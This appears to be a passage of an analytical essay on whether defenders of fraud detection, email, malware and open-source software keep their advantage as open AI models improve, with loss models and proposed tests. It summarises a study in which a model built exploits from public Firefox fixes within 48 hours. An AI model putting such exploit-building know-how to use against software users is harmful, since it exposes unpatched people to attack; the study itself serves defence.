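Attackers can read open-source code too, so defenders of open-source software lose much of their data advantage. The developers' main remaining advantage is the right to change the code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and better methods of directing them and filtering their results. The increase in fixes is good evidence for the better-models view, although the two scans may have covered different amounts of code.

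A security fix can also reveal the flaw it corrects. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months, but anyone can see the corrected code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how quickly an attacker could use this information. They gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each new version of Firefox came out. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

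Each attack took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building the test environment. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

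More frequent releases give attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. Suppose a fix appears in the public code at a random time and ships with the next weekly release. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack has an average of 1.8 days to use it before the release. One who needs 12 hours, the fastest time in the experiment, has an average of 3 days. With daily releases, the first attacker would have no time and the second would have an average of three hours. Users who install updates late stay exposed for longer, and Lohn notes that installing a fix has usually taken much longer than writing it.

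### A simple model of losses

Losses from any kind of attack depend on four quantities:

losses = attempts × share missed × success rate × value

The share missed is 1 minus the detector's recall. The success rate is the share of missed attempts that cause a loss, and the value is the average loss per successful attempt. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts against a bank whose detector has 90% recall. If 5% of the missed attempts succeed and each success costs the bank £400, the bank misses 1,000 attempts, 50 of them succeed, and it loses £20,000.

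If AI triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, losses rise sixfold to £120,000. To return to £20,000 through detection alone, the bank has to cut the share of fraud it misses by a factor of six, which means raising recall from 90% to about 98.3%.

| Response | Losses |
|---|---|
| None | £120,000 |
| Recall rises to 95% | £60,000 |
| Recall rises to 95%, and an extra check stops half of the remaining frauds | £30,000 |
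| As above, and a payment limit halves the average loss | £15,000 |
| Recall rises to 98.3% | £20,000 |

Moderate improvements in both detection and control can do as much as a very large improvement in detection alone, and may be the only option. If the detection ceiling is 0.9, a detector with 98.3% recall must wrongly flag at least 8.3% of legitimate cases, which few banks could accept.

A rise in fraud attempts also makes each alert more likely to be a real fraud. In the earlier example of a million payments, the detector's precision was 8%. If the number of frauds triples to 3,000, precision rises to 21%, because the detector catches three times as many frauds and raises about the same number of false alarms. Investigators would have only 16% more alerts to check.

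The model assumes the four quantities are independent, which is unlikely. If AI also makes attacks look more ordinary and recall falls from 90% to 80%, losses double again, to £240,000. But attempts might triple without raising losses if criminals lack enough mule accounts to receive the money. British scam losses rose in 2025, but apparently more slowly than attempts, so they fit neither extreme.

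In hacking, a single success can cause most of the damage, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the average. Suppose an attacker tries 30 times, the defender misses 10% of the attempts, and 10% of the missed attempts succeed. The attacker then has a 26% chance of getting in at least once. If attempts triple and the success rate doubles, that chance rises to 84%. To bring it back to 26%, the defender would have to catch 98.3% of attempts, up from 90%. A company that falls short may lose its whole network, while a bank that falls short against fraud loses a few more payments.

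### Five questions for any channel

The evidence from fraud suggests five questions about whether a defender is likely to remain effective when attackers get better models. Does the attack pass through the defender's systems? Can the defender observe data fields that the attacker cannot choose? Does it get labels quickly? Does it have the power to act? Does it have a reason to use that power?

| | Card payments | Email | Authorised scams | Malware | Software flaws |
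|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the path | Yes | Yes | Only at the payment | Yes, where antivirus software runs | Rarely |
| Fields the attacker cannot choose | Card history, activity at other shops | Sender's record with other recipients | Recipient account's history | Spread and behaviour on customers' computers | Almost none in open code |
| Speed of labels | Weeks or months | Minutes for bulk mail | Weeks to years | Minutes to days, if at all | Fast, because a working attack proves the flaw |
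| Power to act | Refuse the payment, block the card | Refuse or divert the message | Delay or refuse, often against the customer's wishes | Lock or delete the file | Change the code, then wait for users to update |
| Reason to act | Strong, because banks or shops bear the loss | Moderate, because users may leave | Strong in Britain since 2024, weaker where victims bear the loss | Strong, because customers pay for protection | Mixed, because users bear most losses |

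Defenders are best placed in card payments, although they are slow to get confirmation of which payments were fraudulent. An open model can help a thief write messages or test stolen cards, but it cannot change a stolen card's history. Losses should therefore stay fairly stable if banks keep improving their detectors and checks. The main risk is that thieves become better at persuading customers to approve payments, which would make card fraud more like an authorised scam.

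Email providers get labels quickly only when many people receive the same message. If criminals use AI to write a different message for each target and send each one from a different hijacked account with a good reputation, few people will report the same sender or link. Gmail could then lose some of its advantage against targeted phishing while still blocking nearly all bulk spam.

Defences are weakest overall against authorised scams, so cheaper, more persuasive scam conversations are most likely to raise losses there, unless banks get more power to delay payments or messaging companies share more of what they know.

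As open models improve, small defenders should get better at catching common malware, but vendors with records from customers' computers will probably keep their lead in catching malware that nobody has seen before.

Open-source developers are usually absent when an attack happens and have almost no private data. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly users install the fix, so a better model helps more than it does in card payments, and an open release by a leading AI developer matters more.

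The five questions come from these cases, so their fit with the cases proves little. The Hugging Face intrusion, which was not one of the cases, is a partial test. The company stood in the attacker's path, had private logs, could shut the attacker out and had every reason to do so. It still lost credentials because the attacker's agents moved faster than its response. Against attackers that act at machine speed, a defender's power to act may help little unless it can respond automatically, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

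### Rival predictions

The three views predict different patterns as open models improve.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Losses stay level where defenders have rich records and rise where records are thin; large defenders pull ahead of small ones | A small bank with a strong open model and few records does as well as a large one |
| Better models | Losses rise across many channels soon after a strong open release and fall as defenders upgrade | Losses barely respond to releases or upgrades |
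| Control | Losses change when rules change, and fraud moves to channels without checks | Losses rise sharply behind checks that have not changed |

Ordinary loss totals will rarely show which of these predictions is right, because banks change their data, models and rules at the same time. A better indicator is how quickly an old detector gets worse. A bank could keep a copy of its detector unchanged and measure how much fraud the copy catches each month under the same limit on interventions, using payments on which the bank takes no action. If the decline speeds up after a strong open model appears, attackers are probably benefiting from that model.

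The bank could then retrain the old design on recent records and, separately, train a new design on the old records. Fresh data matters more if the recent records restore most of the lost recall, and the model matters more if only the new design does. Ant International randomly assigned payments to different models, which shows that a company can run this kind of comparison on live traffic.

Large and small banks offer another comparison, because both can use the same open models but large banks have more records. If private data matters most, the gap between their fraud rates should widen as attacks improve. If good models can make up for having fewer records, the gap should narrow as small banks adopt them. Researchers would need to compare banks with similar customers and allow for noisier figures at small banks, where a single large scam can change the annual rate.

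Researchers could test the control view using prices on criminal markets. If checks are the main obstacle, cheaper AI should raise demand for whatever gets past them, such as mule accounts, verified email accounts and stolen browser profiles. Their prices should rise relative to the price of writing messages or talking to victims. Stable prices would be harder to interpret, because criminals might also have found cheaper ways to produce the accounts. Researchers can also use the dates of rule changes, especially if one country delays payments or shifts liability to banks and a similar country does not.

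For software, the number of published flaws is a poor indicator of whether defenders are winning. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The increase could mean defenders are clearing old flaws before attackers find them, or that attackers have many more fixes to study. A more useful measure is the share of flaws that attackers exploit before most users install the fix. If that share rises as open models improve, faster discovery is helping attackers more than fixes are helping users.
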